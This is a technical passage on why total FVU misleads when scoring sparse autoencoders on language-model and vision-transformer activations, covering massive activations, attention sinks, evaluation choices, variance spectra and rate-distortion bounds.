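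### Whether PC1 deserves its weight

There is a case for leaving PC1 in the score, because it is part of the activation and the language model depends on it. When Delisle and Tan replaced the PC1 component with its average, Qwen's next-token loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 2.60 to 4.61. An SAE that reconstructed PC1 badly would be a poor substitute for the activation, and total FVU would correctly give it a worse score.

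This is a good reason to check PC1, but a weak reason to rank models by total FVU. All nine sets of SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so their error on it doesn't distinguish them. The rest of the total score is content error multiplied by a property of the language model.

The directions outside PC1 also hold most of the information that interpretability researchers want to read. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers on activations for four tasks, including sentiment and news topic. For Qwen, average accuracy was 86.2% with the full activations, 86.3% with PC1 removed and 38.7% with PC1 alone. When they tried to predict how common the current token is in their training text, PC1 accounted for none of the variation in Qwen, while the other directions accounted for 92%. By these tests, the directions outside PC1 contain nearly all of the readable information but only 0.11% of the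 variance, so a score weighted by variance gives them almost no weight.

Content FVU is still a variance-weighted average, over d − 1 directions instead of d, so the second and third principal components can dominate it in the same way if they are large enough.

### Why SAEs rebuild PC1 so accurately

Training minimises the same squared error that FVU measures, so it also gives high-variance directions more weight. In Qwen, missing 0.11% of the variance along PC1 adds as much squared error as missing all the variance outside it. An SAE can therefore reach a total FVU of 0.00037 only if its error along PC1 is tiny. Since s, the share of squared error along PC1, is below 0.3%, the unexplained fraction of variance along PC1 is at most about one in a million.

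PC1 is also easy for an SAE to represent. Along a single direction v, the activation is a number a times v. TopK coefficients can't be negative in Delisle and Tan's SAEs, so the SAE needs only two dictionary directions, one along v for when a is positive and one along −v for when it is negative.

But an exact reconstruction doesn't require a feature that points along v. Suppose a is 100 and u is a direction perpendicular to v. Two features pointing along 0.5v + 0.87u and 0.5v − 0.87u, each with a coefficient of 100, add up to 100v because their u components cancel. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many such solutions have zero error when PC1 is the only thing to reconstruct. TopK limits how many features are active but doesn't penalize large coefficients, so the training loss is the same for all these solutions.

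The SAEs mostly learn solutions of this second kind. Each of the ten models that Delisle and Tan examined (the nine above and Llama-3.1-70B) has between 38 and 106 features partly aligned with PC1, and these features differ between training runs. Half of the dictionaries contain no feature that points mostly along PC1.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) examines features in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Many of these features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so two features cover one line, and some of them reconstruct PC1. When the researchers removed the directions spanned by such features from the activations and trained a new SAE, it learned almost no dense features. This suggests that the features reflect a persistent signal in the activations rather than an accident of training.

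### What PC1 costs the other directions

Features used for PC1 are unavailable for anything else. PC1 dominates largely because a few tokens have massive activations, and on those tokens almost no features are left for other directions. Delisle and Tan counted the active features whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of the 64 active features meet this threshold on large-norm tokens, which make up 1.4% to 2.9% of the text.

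The threshold is low, so the count somewhat overstates the effect. A feature with a squared cosine of 0.01 has 99% of its squared length in other directions and may also reconstruct some of the content. Even so, Qwen's mean squared error outside PC1 is 18 times higher on large-norm tokens than on ordinary ones.

Ordinary tokens are mostly unaffected in the smaller models. GPT-2's SAEs use about 3 PC1-aligned features per ordinary token, and Pythia-1.4B's use about 1. Qwen's use 27, which leaves 37 for the rest of the activation. This is probably part of why Qwen ranks last. When Delisle and Tan removed PC1 before training, Qwen's content FVU fell from 0.33 to 0.22, which moved it from ninth place to sixth, while the other eight models improved by less than 5%.

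A fixed number of active features may explain why so many go to a signal that one or two could carry. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) reports SAEs for twelve image models in which the number of active features varies from token to token. In all twelve, high-norm tokens use fewer features than the average token. In DINOv2-base, they use 7.3 features, compared with an average of 29.4, and their FVU is 0.001. A TopK SAE gains nothing by leaving any of its 64 slots empty, so it can spread PC1 across all of them. This explanation is plausible but not demonstrated, because images also differ from text in other ways.

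Equal overall scores can also hide poor reconstruction on particular tokens. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) compare a standard SAE for Qwen3-8B with one whose encoder depends less on the length of the activation. Both have an overall FVE of 0.77, but on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations, the standard SAE scores −184 and the other scores 0.33. The −184 is hard to reconcile with the overall 0.77, because tokens with long activations should weigh heavily in a pooled score. The two figures may be averages of different kinds, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

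### Lowering w1 in a vision model

The nine language models differ in much more than w1, so a cleaner test would be to change w1 within one model and see which score changes. Delisle and Tan came close to doing this with DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels.

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. In DINOv2, some patches have extremely long activations. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), following earlier work by Darcet and colleagues, reports that these make up 2.37% of patches and tend to appear in background regions with little information. According to *DINO-QPM* (2026), Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model uses these patches to store information about the whole image. They trained versions of the model with registers, which are extra tokens that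 don't correspond to any part of the image and can hold this information instead.

Registers can be added without retraining the model. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the long activations to a small set of neurons and shows that redirecting those neurons can move the outliers to any chosen patch. Delisle and Tan used this method to move the neurons' output into an added register, first for two neurons and then for 50. They also tested a version of DINOv2 trained with four registers. In each condition they trained new SAEs on the image patches, leaving out the registers.

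| Condition | w1 | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DINOv2-base | 96.2% | 0.013 | 0.343 |
| Two neurons redirected | 75.7% | 0.085 | 0.349 |
| 50 neurons redirected | 4.0% | 0.415 | 0.429 |
| Trained with registers | 4.0% | 0.428 | 0.441 |

Redirecting two neurons raised total FVU to 6.5 times its original value but raised content FVU by less than 2%. Redirecting 50 raised total FVU to 32 times its original value and content FVU by 25%. Most of the increase in total FVU comes from the loss of a direction that was large and easy to rebuild, so the totals alone would overstate how much harder registers make DINOv2's activations to reconstruct.

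Content FVU rose 25%, so it isn't perfectly stable either. Once the outliers are gone, PC1 is a different direction with only 4% of the variance, so the content score no longer leaves out the same thing. The long patches may also have contributed variance outside the old PC1 that was easy to reconstruct. And redirecting 50 neurons changes the model's computation, so the content may really have become harder to reconstruct.

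This experiment is still stronger evidence than the comparison of nine models, because the first three conditions share the same trained weights. But the experiment is small. The SAEs had 6,144 features and were trained on patches from 512 images, then scored on 128 other images.

### Text length, dictionary size and k

The split of FVU is an identity, so it needs no replication, but the measured values come from one preprint. Delisle and Tan have released their code and SAEs, so others can check the values.

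Their texts are at most 128 tokens long, which makes PC1 look more dominant than it would in longer documents. They scored a publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M on texts of different lengths. In 128-token chunks, w1 was 88%, total FVU was 0.024 and content FVU was 0.194. In 2,049-token contexts, made by joining texts, w1 fell to 33% and total FVU rose to 0.119, while content FVU fell slightly to 0.178. The ratio of content FVU to total FVU therefore fell from 8 to 1.5. The large ratios in the nine-model table come from short Wikipedia passages and won't carry over unchanged to long documents.

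The dictionaries are small as well. In separate GPT-2 runs, doubling the dictionary lowered content FVU from 0.149 to 0.131, and doubling k from 64 to 128 lowered it to 0.113, the same value as Pythia-70M in the main table. Total FVU fell in proportion each time because w1 stayed the same. Within one model, then, the SAE with the lower content FVU also has the lower total FVU.

The fixed k is a more serious problem when comparing models. Sixty-four features are an eighth of Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions but a sixty-fourth of Pythia-6.9B's 4,096. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between activation width and content FVU is 0.86 (again calculated from the table). Wider models may have content that is harder to decompose, or they may just need more than 64 features. The table doesn't provide enough information to distinguish these explanations, so Pythia-70M having the lowest content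 FVU doesn't establish that its activations are the easiest to reconstruct.

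## How a few tokens with very large activations set the score

In most of the models measured so far, PC1's variance comes from a few tokens, often just the first token of each text. These tokens' activations have far larger norms than all the others and point in nearly the same direction. w1 depends on how common these tokens are in the evaluation data, and total FVU depends on w1. Text length, tokenizer settings and layer can therefore each change an autoencoder's score by a large factor even when its errors on ordinary tokens stay the same.

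### Massive activations and attention sinks

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. Here "activation" means a single coordinate, not the whole vector. They count a coordinate as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median at that layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. The massive values appeared in only two coordinates and at no more than two tokens per text.

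The tokens with massive activations vary by model. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has them. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or line break has them too. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B also have them at other punctuation and at some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of".

The massive values hardly depend on what the text is about, and the model relies on them as constants. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest one averaged 2,557 across 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141. Replacing the massive values with their averages left the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text at 5.47, while setting them to zero made it infinite.

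The main known use of these very large activations is in attention. An attention head gathers information from earlier tokens using weights that add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to gather still has to put its weight somewhere. Many heads put it on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. The head reads a vector close to zero from that token, so it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes sinks in some models that differ from the one at the first token.

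### How early layers write a single direction

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the sudden appearance of massive values to one or two early feed-forward blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. In Llama 2 7B, the second layer's feed-forward block writes the values, and the block in the second-to-last layer cancels them by adding nearly the same values with the opposite sign. The blocks in between add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller in the same coordinates, so the massive values stay in the residual stream for most of the model's depth.

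In Qwen2.5-7B, they found that the fourth and fifth layers write the spike. Delisle and Tan identified the same two layers with a different method, looking for the early feed-forward blocks with the largest output along PC1. Removing PC1 from the fourth layer's output raised Qwen's next-token loss from 2.58 to 10.11. Restoring PC1 at the middle layer didn't help, which suggests that the layers in between use it.

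The arithmetic of these blocks explains why the spikes share a direction. Let h be a token's normalized input to the block. For the few coordinates k that become massive, the output is approximately

$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2$$

Because the trigger direction s is nearly the same for all of these coordinates, the output is one number, (s·h)², multiplied by one fixed vector with entries λₖ. A token that lines up with s gets a large multiple of that vector, and most tokens get almost none of it. After the block, the cosines between different spike tokens (the tokens with massive values) approach 1. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an even simpler trigger, in which a single coordinate of the block's input controls whether a token develops massive values.

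The first token lines up with s because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, and training can tune that map to point the result along s. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each vocabulary item in first position in seven models. In every model, at least 98% of the items became spike tokens there, but they rarely did at later positions. Punctuation can also line up with s because it attends mostly to itself in the early layers.

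One such token is enough to create a dominant direction, as Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The top direction of a set of vectors is the one with the largest sum of squared projections, so its sum is at least as large as the sum along the first token's own direction. That direction captures all of M and some fraction α of R, which gives

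$$\text{share of the top direction} \;\ge\; \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

If M is 99 times R, the share is at least 99%, even if the other activations are all perpendicular to the first (α = 0).

The theorem applies to activations with no mean subtracted, while w1 is a share of variance around the mean. The difference is small here because rare spikes add little to the mean. The researchers also tested the cause directly in Llama 3 8B by deleting what the first feed-forward block adds to the start token. The start token's activation then stayed at most twice as long as the others, instead of about 100 times as long, and the activations no longer collapsed onto one direction.

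### A model with two kinds of token

A simplified model shows how much the score can move. Suppose every text has n tokens. One of them has an activation of length S = 100 along a fixed direction v. The others scatter evenly around zero in a great many directions, with a total variance of 1. The spike tokens then create a variance of S²(1/n)(1 − 1/n) along v, and the ordinary tokens contribute 1 − 1/n spread over everything else. Dividing both by 1 − 1/n gives

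$$w_1 \approx \frac{S^2/n}{S^2/n + 1}$$

With 128-token texts, S²/n is 78.1 and w1 is 98.7%. With 2,048-token texts, S²/n is 4.9 and w1 is 83.0%.

An SAE that reconstructs v exactly and leaves 20% of the remaining variance unexplained would have a total FVU of 0.2 × (1 − w1), which is 0.0025 on the short texts and 0.034 on the long ones. The dictionary and the error on every ordinary token are the same in both cases, but the score is 13 times worse on the long texts because spikes are rarer there.

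Most of the variance in this example comes from whether each token is a spike, which is one bit of information per token. A reconstruction that outputs 100v for spikes and zero for everything else would explain 98.7% of the variance on the short texts. Real spikes are nearly constant too. Going by the mean and standard deviation above, replacing the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B with its mean would leave an average squared error of only 0.3% of its mean square.

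A crude method can therefore score well. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, sorted Pythia-70M's activations into 4,096 clusters and replaced each activation with the centre of its cluster. At layer 3, this explained 85.7% of the variance. Delisle and Tan measured a w1 of 82% at the same layer, on different text. If PC1 had a similar share in Heimersheim's data, the clusters explained only about a fifth of the variance outside it. When he reconstructed PC1 exactly and clustered the rest, the total rose only to 86.0%, which is consistent with this estimate.

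The size of a spike matters more than its frequency because the formula squares it, and size varies for reasons that have little to do with how well a model predicts text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models that each differed from a standard model in one respect. The standard model had a largest activation of 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1. Adding a second normalization after each block cut the largest activation to 520 and improved perplexity slightly to 9.8, while attention sinks stayed about as common. Turning off weight decay, a routine training penalty on large weights, raised the largest activation to 12,275, with a perplexity of 10.4.

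If S is scaled by the same proportions in the two-kinds-of-token model, with 128-token texts and a content FVU of 0.2, total FVU is 0.082 for the model with extra normalization and 0.00025 for the one without weight decay, a difference of more than 300-fold. These totals are only illustrative, because the researchers trained no SAEs on these models and the variance of ordinary tokens may also have changed. Still, a normalization layer or a training setting could plausibly make total FVU differ this much between two models with nearly equal predictive ability.

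### Text length in real models

Delisle and Tan measured w1 at two maximum text lengths, 128 and 512 tokens, which provides a check on the formula. Most of their Wikipedia passages are short, so raising the limit increased the average length only from 77 to 100 tokens for GPT-2 and from 78 to 106 for Llama-3.1-8B. If each text has a fixed number of spikes, the ratio w1/(1 − w1) should be inversely proportional to length. Based on the values at the 128-token limit, this predicts a w1 of 95.7% for GPT-2 and 95.4% for Llama at the 512-token limit. The measured values are 95.6% and 95.5%.

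The same rule gives a w1 of roughly 52% for Llama on full 2,048-token documents, but about 97% for Qwen-2.5-7B, whose spikes are much larger relative to its other activations. Both values are extrapolations from short passages, and Qwen's would be even higher if new spikes appeared late in a document. Longer texts should therefore reduce PC1's dominance in every model, but at much shorter lengths in some models than in others.

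Results for the public Pythia-160M SAE cover a wider range of lengths. The table adds the 512-token result to the two given earlier and shows the w1 that the rule predicts from the 128-token measurement.

| Tokens per context | w1 | Predicted w1 | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | – | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 512 | 66.6% | 63.9% | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 30.6% | 0.119 | 0.178 |

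The prediction is within three percentage points both times. Two papers using this same SAE could report that it explains 98% and 88% of the variance if they split their text differently.

### Leaving tokens out

If the spikes occur only at the first position, leaving that position out of the evaluation should remove the problem. Delisle and Tan recalculated w1 on several selections of tokens from texts of up to 128 tokens.

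| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start token added | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

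In GPT-2 and in Llama with its usual settings, leaving out the first position is enough. This is consistent with a separate experiment in which Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 value with the average value at that position. Llama's loss stayed at 2.60 and GPT-2's rose only from 3.929 to 3.933, so in these two models PC1 gives the later layers almost no information beyond a token's position. The same replacement raised Qwen's loss from 2.58 to 4.44, so position alone doesn't determine Qwen's spikes.

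Qwen and the Pythia models have spikes at later positions too. Qwen seems to have a fixed number of these per text. With the first position excluded, raising the length limit to 512 lowered Qwen's w1/(1 − w1) by 27%, close to the 29% expected if the added tokens contained no spikes. In Pythia-1.4B, w1 rose slightly, from 91.6% to 92.0%, so new spikes must keep appearing further into the text.

Many tokenizers put a special start token in front of every text, and omitting it has opposite effects on Llama and Gemma. Without a start token, Llama's w1 is 91.3% even after the first position is excluded. This is probably because the start token normally acts as the sink, and without it the model uses ordinary tokens at more than one position instead. Gemma-2-2B has no dominant direction without a start token.

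With the start token present, Gemma drops only to 66.7%, probably because of how the evaluation code arranged the texts. In the runs with a limit of 512, leaving out the first position changed nothing, which suggests that padding came before the start token. Leaving out special tokens by name avoids this problem, and w1 then drops to 14.9%.

Published SAEs for the same layer can therefore have very different scores. Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, leaves out start and end tokens. Delisle and Tan also left them out when they scored one of its layer-16 SAEs, which has 32,000 features and about 32 active per token. Its total FVU was 0.371 and its content FVU was 0.378. Their own layer-16 SAE, scored with the start token included, had a total FVU of 0.0083 and a content FVU of 0.255. The Llama Scope SAE looks 45 times worse by total FVU but is 1.5 times worse by content FVU,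 and it uses half as many active features.

### Choosing a layer

w1 also depends on depth, because early layers add the spike and late layers remove it. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan measured a w1 of 94% at layer 3, 93% at layer 12 and 11% at layer 23, the last layer (counting from zero). In Pythia-160M, w1 is 5% in the token embeddings, 21% at layer 1, 59% at layer 2 and 93% at layer 3. It stays above 90% until layer 7, falls to 45% at layer 10 and rises again to 64% at layer 11. In untrained copies of the model, w1 is between 3.7% and 5.0% at every layer, so the dominant direction develops during training.

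An SAE that reconstructs PC1 exactly and has a content FVU of 0.2 would have a total FVU of 0.014 at layer 5 of Pythia-160M and 0.109 at layer 10. A plot of total FVU against depth would make activations look almost eight times harder to reconstruct at layer 10, even though the content FVU is the same at both layers.

The spectrum flattens again because late blocks cancel the spike and the activations of ordinary tokens grow. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues find that this growth begins around 40–60% of the way through a model, and that the start token's activation goes from more than 1,000 times as long as the others to less than ten times as long. They also found an exception in Gemma 7B, where activations are already long after the embedding layer. The start token stands out in that model because the model shortens the activations of all the other tokens, then lengthens them again near the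 end. Comparing models at the same relative depth is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that their spikes are at the same stage.

### Filtering by length in Qwen Scope

Evaluators can also leave out long activations wherever they occur. This matters for Qwen Scope, a public set of SAEs whose developers removed extremely long activations from the training data without stating the cutoff. Delisle and Tan scored six of these SAEs on Qwen3-8B-Base, first on all tokens and then without activations longer than 5, 10 or 20 times the median. The table shows the results for the three SAEs with k = 50, using the cutoff of 10 times the median.

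| Layer | w1, all tokens | Total FVU, all tokens | Total FVU, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.7% | 1.02 | 0.240 |
| 18 | 99.1% | 0.225 | 0.329 |
| 30 | 75.0% | 0.074 | 0.283 |

The filter removes only 0.8% of tokens, about one per 128-token context, but it reverses the order of layers 7 and 30. On all tokens, layer 7 looks 14 times harder to reconstruct than layer 30. On the tokens that remain after filtering, layer 7 is the easiest of the three layers, and the hardest layer's score is only 1.4 times layer 7's.

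Filtering lowers the score at layer 7 and raises it at the other two because it removes both variance and error. At layer 7, the SAE reconstructs the spikes so badly that its FVU is above 1, so removing them lowers the score. At layer 18, the SAE misses only about 4% of the variance along PC1, so removing the spikes takes away a larger share of the variance than of the error and raises the score.

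Removing PC1 from the score, as content FVU does, doesn't remove the effect of the spike tokens in these SAEs. At layer 7, content FVU is 178 on all tokens and 0.247 on filtered ones, so nearly all of the error outside PC1 must come from the spike tokens. This is probably because the encoder wasn't trained on such long activations and produces enormous coefficients on features that point in other directions. The error also distorts comparisons between SAEs at the same layer. Doubling k to 100 worsens ordinary FVU at layer 7 to 1.10 on all tokens but improves it to 0.208 on filtered tokens.

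A cutoff set as a multiple of the median can remove tokens with very large activations in the middle of a model but miss them near the end. At layers 7 and 18, all three cutoffs remove the same share of tokens and give the same scores. At layer 30, where the ordinary activations are longer, a cutoff of 20 times the median removes nothing, and the FVU is 0.074 instead of 0.283.

### Pooled and per-token ratios

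FVU as defined so far is a pooled ratio, in which the errors and the variances are each averaged over tokens before the division. Some software instead divides token by token and then averages the ratios:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{per token}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\|x-\mu\|^2}\right]$$

Heimersheim pointed this out after he compared his clustering results with SAEBench scores and the comparison made no sense. He had computed the pooled version, while SAEBench and SAELens, a software library for SAEs, used the per-token version at the time. He had also forgotten to subtract the mean, which raised his layer-4 result from 72% to 80% of variance explained, but he considered the difference in definitions the more important error.

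The pooled ratio weights each token by its squared distance from the mean, so spikes dominate the denominator. The per-token ratio weights every token's relative error equally, so one spike among 128 tokens has a weight of 1/128.

In the earlier example, suppose each ordinary token has a squared length of 1 and an error of 0.2, and the SAE reconstructs the spikes perfectly. Going from 128-token to 2,048-token texts raises the pooled FVU from 0.0025 to 0.034, but the per-token FVU rises only from 0.123 to 0.199. The per-token FVU is still too low on short texts because the spike pulls the mean away from the ordinary tokens. Their average squared distance from the mean is 1.61 instead of 1, which makes their relative errors look smaller.

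This makes the per-token version much steadier, but it can hide a serious failure. If the SAE gets the length of each spike wrong by 5%, the squared error on that token is 25. On the short texts, this doubles the pooled FVU to 0.0050 but raises the per-token FVU by only about 0.00002. Such an error could greatly affect a model that relies on the spike. The per-token version also gives a large weight to errors on tokens close to the mean. A token with a squared distance of 0.1 and a squared error of 0.2 has a ratio of 2, however little that error affects the model. Heimersheim finds the per-token version less principled and couldn't think of a natural quantity it corresponds to.

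For the Pythia-70M SAEs he plotted, the two versions were roughly proportional within a layer, so either would rank SAEs for the same layer similarly. But the ratio between them was different at layers 3 and 4. A conversion factor from one layer therefore can't be used on another, and there is even less reason to expect it to work for a different language model.

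## How the rest of the variance spectrum affects difficulty

After the mean and PC1 are removed, d − 1 directions remain, and language models differ in how the remaining variance is spread over them. Delisle and Tan found that the 64 largest components after PC1 hold 66% of that variance in Pythia-70M but only 26% in Pythia-6.9B. An autoencoder that can use only a few directions per token can therefore capture more of the variance in the smaller model, even if it works equally well on both, so content FVU will tend to be lower for the smaller model.

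### Describing a spectrum with one number

The participation ratio (PR) turns a spectrum into an effective number of directions:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_d)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots + \lambda_d^2}$$

In words, PR squares the total variance and divides the result by the sum of the squared variances. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes it as a count of equally active dimensions. Variances of (25, 25, 25, 25) give 10,000/2,500 = 4, and variances of (97, 1, 1, 1) give 10,000/9,412 = 1.06.

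The participation ratio (PR) squares the variances, so the largest ones dominate it. It cannot exceed 1/w1², where w1 is PC1's share of the variance, so when PC1 is dominant, PR contains almost no information about the other directions. For example, the spectra (97, 1, 1, 1) and (97, 3, 0, 0) both have a PR of 1.06, but their PRs are 3 and 1 once the top direction is removed. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log on SAEs for Pythia models, describes removing the top direction before computing PR as standard practice.

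The variances follow a power law in which the i-th variance is proportional to i^(−α), so a larger α means faster decay. With four directions and a top variance of 12, α = 1 gives variances of 12, 6, 4 and 3 and a PR of 3.0. With α = 2, the variances are 12, 3, 1.33 and 0.75, and the PR is 1.9.

Width and decay rate interact. The table shows PR for exact power laws, along with the share of variance outside the 64 largest components. The two widths are those of Pythia-70M and Pythia-6.9B.

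| Exponent α | PR, d = 512 | PR, d = 4,096 | Variance beyond 64 components, d = 512 | Same, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 282 | 1,800 | 67% | 88% |
| 1.0 | 28 | 48 | 30% | 47% |
| 1.5 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The extra directions of a wider model hold a lot of variance when the spectrum decays slowly, but almost none when it decays fast, in which case width hardly matters. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025), which fits power laws to the activations inside feed-forward blocks, makes the same point for exponents above 2.

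The share of directions needed to explain 80% of the variance falls gradually as α increases. For an exact power law over 768 directions, it is about half at α = 0.7, a quarter at α = 1 and a twelfth at α = 1.2, so small differences in α matter throughout this range. That paper instead describes a sharp transition near α = 1.2, with at least half of the directions needed below it and fewer than 10% above it. It is right about exponents above 1.2 but overstates the number of directions needed between 0.7 and 1.2.

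### Measured spectra

*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) measured spectra at the final layer of six models on Wikipedia text, after subtracting the mean but without removing PC1.

| Model | Width | PR | Directions holding 90% of variance | As a share of width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 1.4 | 2 | 0.3% |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 1.17 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 113 | 309 | 60% |
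| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 23 | 335 | 37% |
| Qwen3 | 1,024 | 31 | 456 | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 19 | 723 | 20% |

GPT-2 medium and Qwen3 have the same width, but capturing 90% of the variance takes one direction in GPT-2 medium and 456 in Qwen3, so model family matters more than width here.

How the two Qwen2.5 models compare depends on the summary used. The 7B model is four times as wide as the 0.5B model. Its PR is slightly lower, which suggests that it uses no more directions, but it needs more than twice as many to reach 90% of the variance. PR mostly reflects the few largest variances and misses the long tail. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) makes a similar observation about effective rank, an entropy-based measure that is more sensitive to the tail than PR.

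The participation ratio (PR) didn't rise between the two Qwen2.5 models, even though the tail grew considerably. This limits what we can conclude from *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), which reports that the PRs of certain subspaces, defined by groups of prompts, don't rise with model width. The paper covers eighteen models from six families, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, and presents this result as evidence that the underlying spectrum isn't high-rank.

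PC1 distorts PR most in the middle layers. At the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, Quemy found a PR of 1.02, with at least 99% of the variance in one direction. In the research log, PR was about 10% of the width in the early layers of both Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. In the middle layers, it fell to 4.0 in Pythia-70M and 1.2 in Pythia-410M.

The sources disagree about how concentrated Pythia-70M's variance is. Quemy reports that it doesn't collapse onto a few directions at any layer he measured. The log's PR of 4.0 implies that PC1 holds at most half of the variance at layer 3, whereas Delisle and Tan measured 82% there. Delisle and Tan's use of short passages probably explains part of the difference.

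*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) covers larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-32B and Gemma-3-27B. After scaling activations to unit length and subtracting the mean, the researchers found that 30 principal components explain 40–90% of the variance, depending on the model. But they pooled activations from all layers, so some of this variance comes from differences between layers. Those differences are absent when an autoencoder is trained on a single layer.

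### The best possible code for Gaussian data

We can separate the effect of the spectrum from the quality of the autoencoder by asking what a perfect method would score. Information theory answers this for Gaussian data when the budget is a number of bits. For one Gaussian number with variance σ², reaching a mean squared error of D takes at least

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D}$$

bits, a formula that *Learning to compress and search visual data in large-scale systems* (2019) also extends to several independent numbers with different variances. Strictly, the limit applies when coding many samples together, so fractions of a bit make sense. Each extra bit divides the error by four.

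The principal components of Gaussian data are independent, so the problem is how to divide the bits among them. An extra bit removes three quarters of whatever error remains along a component, so it should always go where the most error remains. The result is reverse water-filling, which *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) states as the classical theorem for this problem. The best code has a single error level θ, the water level. Components with more variance than θ get just enough bits to bring their error down to θ. Components with less variance get no bits, so all of their variance remains as error:

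$$\varepsilon_i = \min(\lambda_i, \theta), \qquad R = \sum_i \max\!\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\lambda_i}{\theta}\right)$$

Suppose two models each have a total variance of 100, and we encode each activation with 4 bits. The first model has four components, each with a variance of 25. Each component gets one bit, so θ is 25/4 = 6.25. The total error is 4 × 6.25 = 25, and FVU is 25/100 = 0.25.

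The second has variances of (97, 1, 1, 1). Giving all 4 bits to the top component would reduce its error to 97/256 = 0.38, below the error of 1 along each of the others, so moving some of those bits to the others lowers the total error. The best split gives the top component 3.475 bits and the others 0.175 bits each. The error along every component is then the water level, (97/256)^(1/4) = 0.785, and FVU is 4 × 0.785/100 = 0.031.

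Both codes are optimal, but FVU is eight times higher for the first model. The whole difference comes from the spectrum.

Removing the top direction from the score reverses the order of the two models. In the first model, the FVU is 0.25 when any one of the four equal directions is left out of the score. In the second, the best code loses 78% of the variance outside the top direction. A code designed to minimise total error gives few bits to small components, which raises its content FVU.

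Coding PC1 separately fixes this problem. With 4 bits for the remaining three components, variances of (1, 1, 1) and (25, 25, 25) both give an FVU of 0.16. These scores match because both remaining spectra are flat. If the remaining variances are instead (7, 7, 7) in one model and (16, 4, 1) in another, the totals are equal, but with 3 bits the best FVU is 0.25 for the first and 3/21 = 0.14 for the second. The best scores differ by a factor of 1.75 even though neither model has a mean offset or a dominant PC1 left.

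### Spectral flatness

When every component is above the water level, the best FVU has a simple form. Let G be the geometric mean of the d variances and A their ordinary mean. Solving the rate equation for θ gives G·2^(−2R/d), and the total error is dθ, so

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\min} = \frac{G}{A}\; 2^{-2R/d}$$

The ratio G/A is the spectral flatness. It equals 1 when all the variances are equal and falls towards 0 as they become more uneven. The other factor depends only on the number of bits per dimension. For (16, 4, 1), G is 4 and A is 7, so the flatness is 0.57. With one bit per dimension, the best FVU is a quarter of the flatness, or 0.14, as before. For (97, 1, 1, 1), the flatness is 0.126 and the best FVU is 0.031, also as before.

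Under the formula, the best score depends on both spectrum and width. Two models with equal flatness and the same number of bits per dimension have the same best score. If their flatness values are instead 0.6 and 0.2, their best scores differ threefold, provided the number of bits is large enough for the formula to hold.

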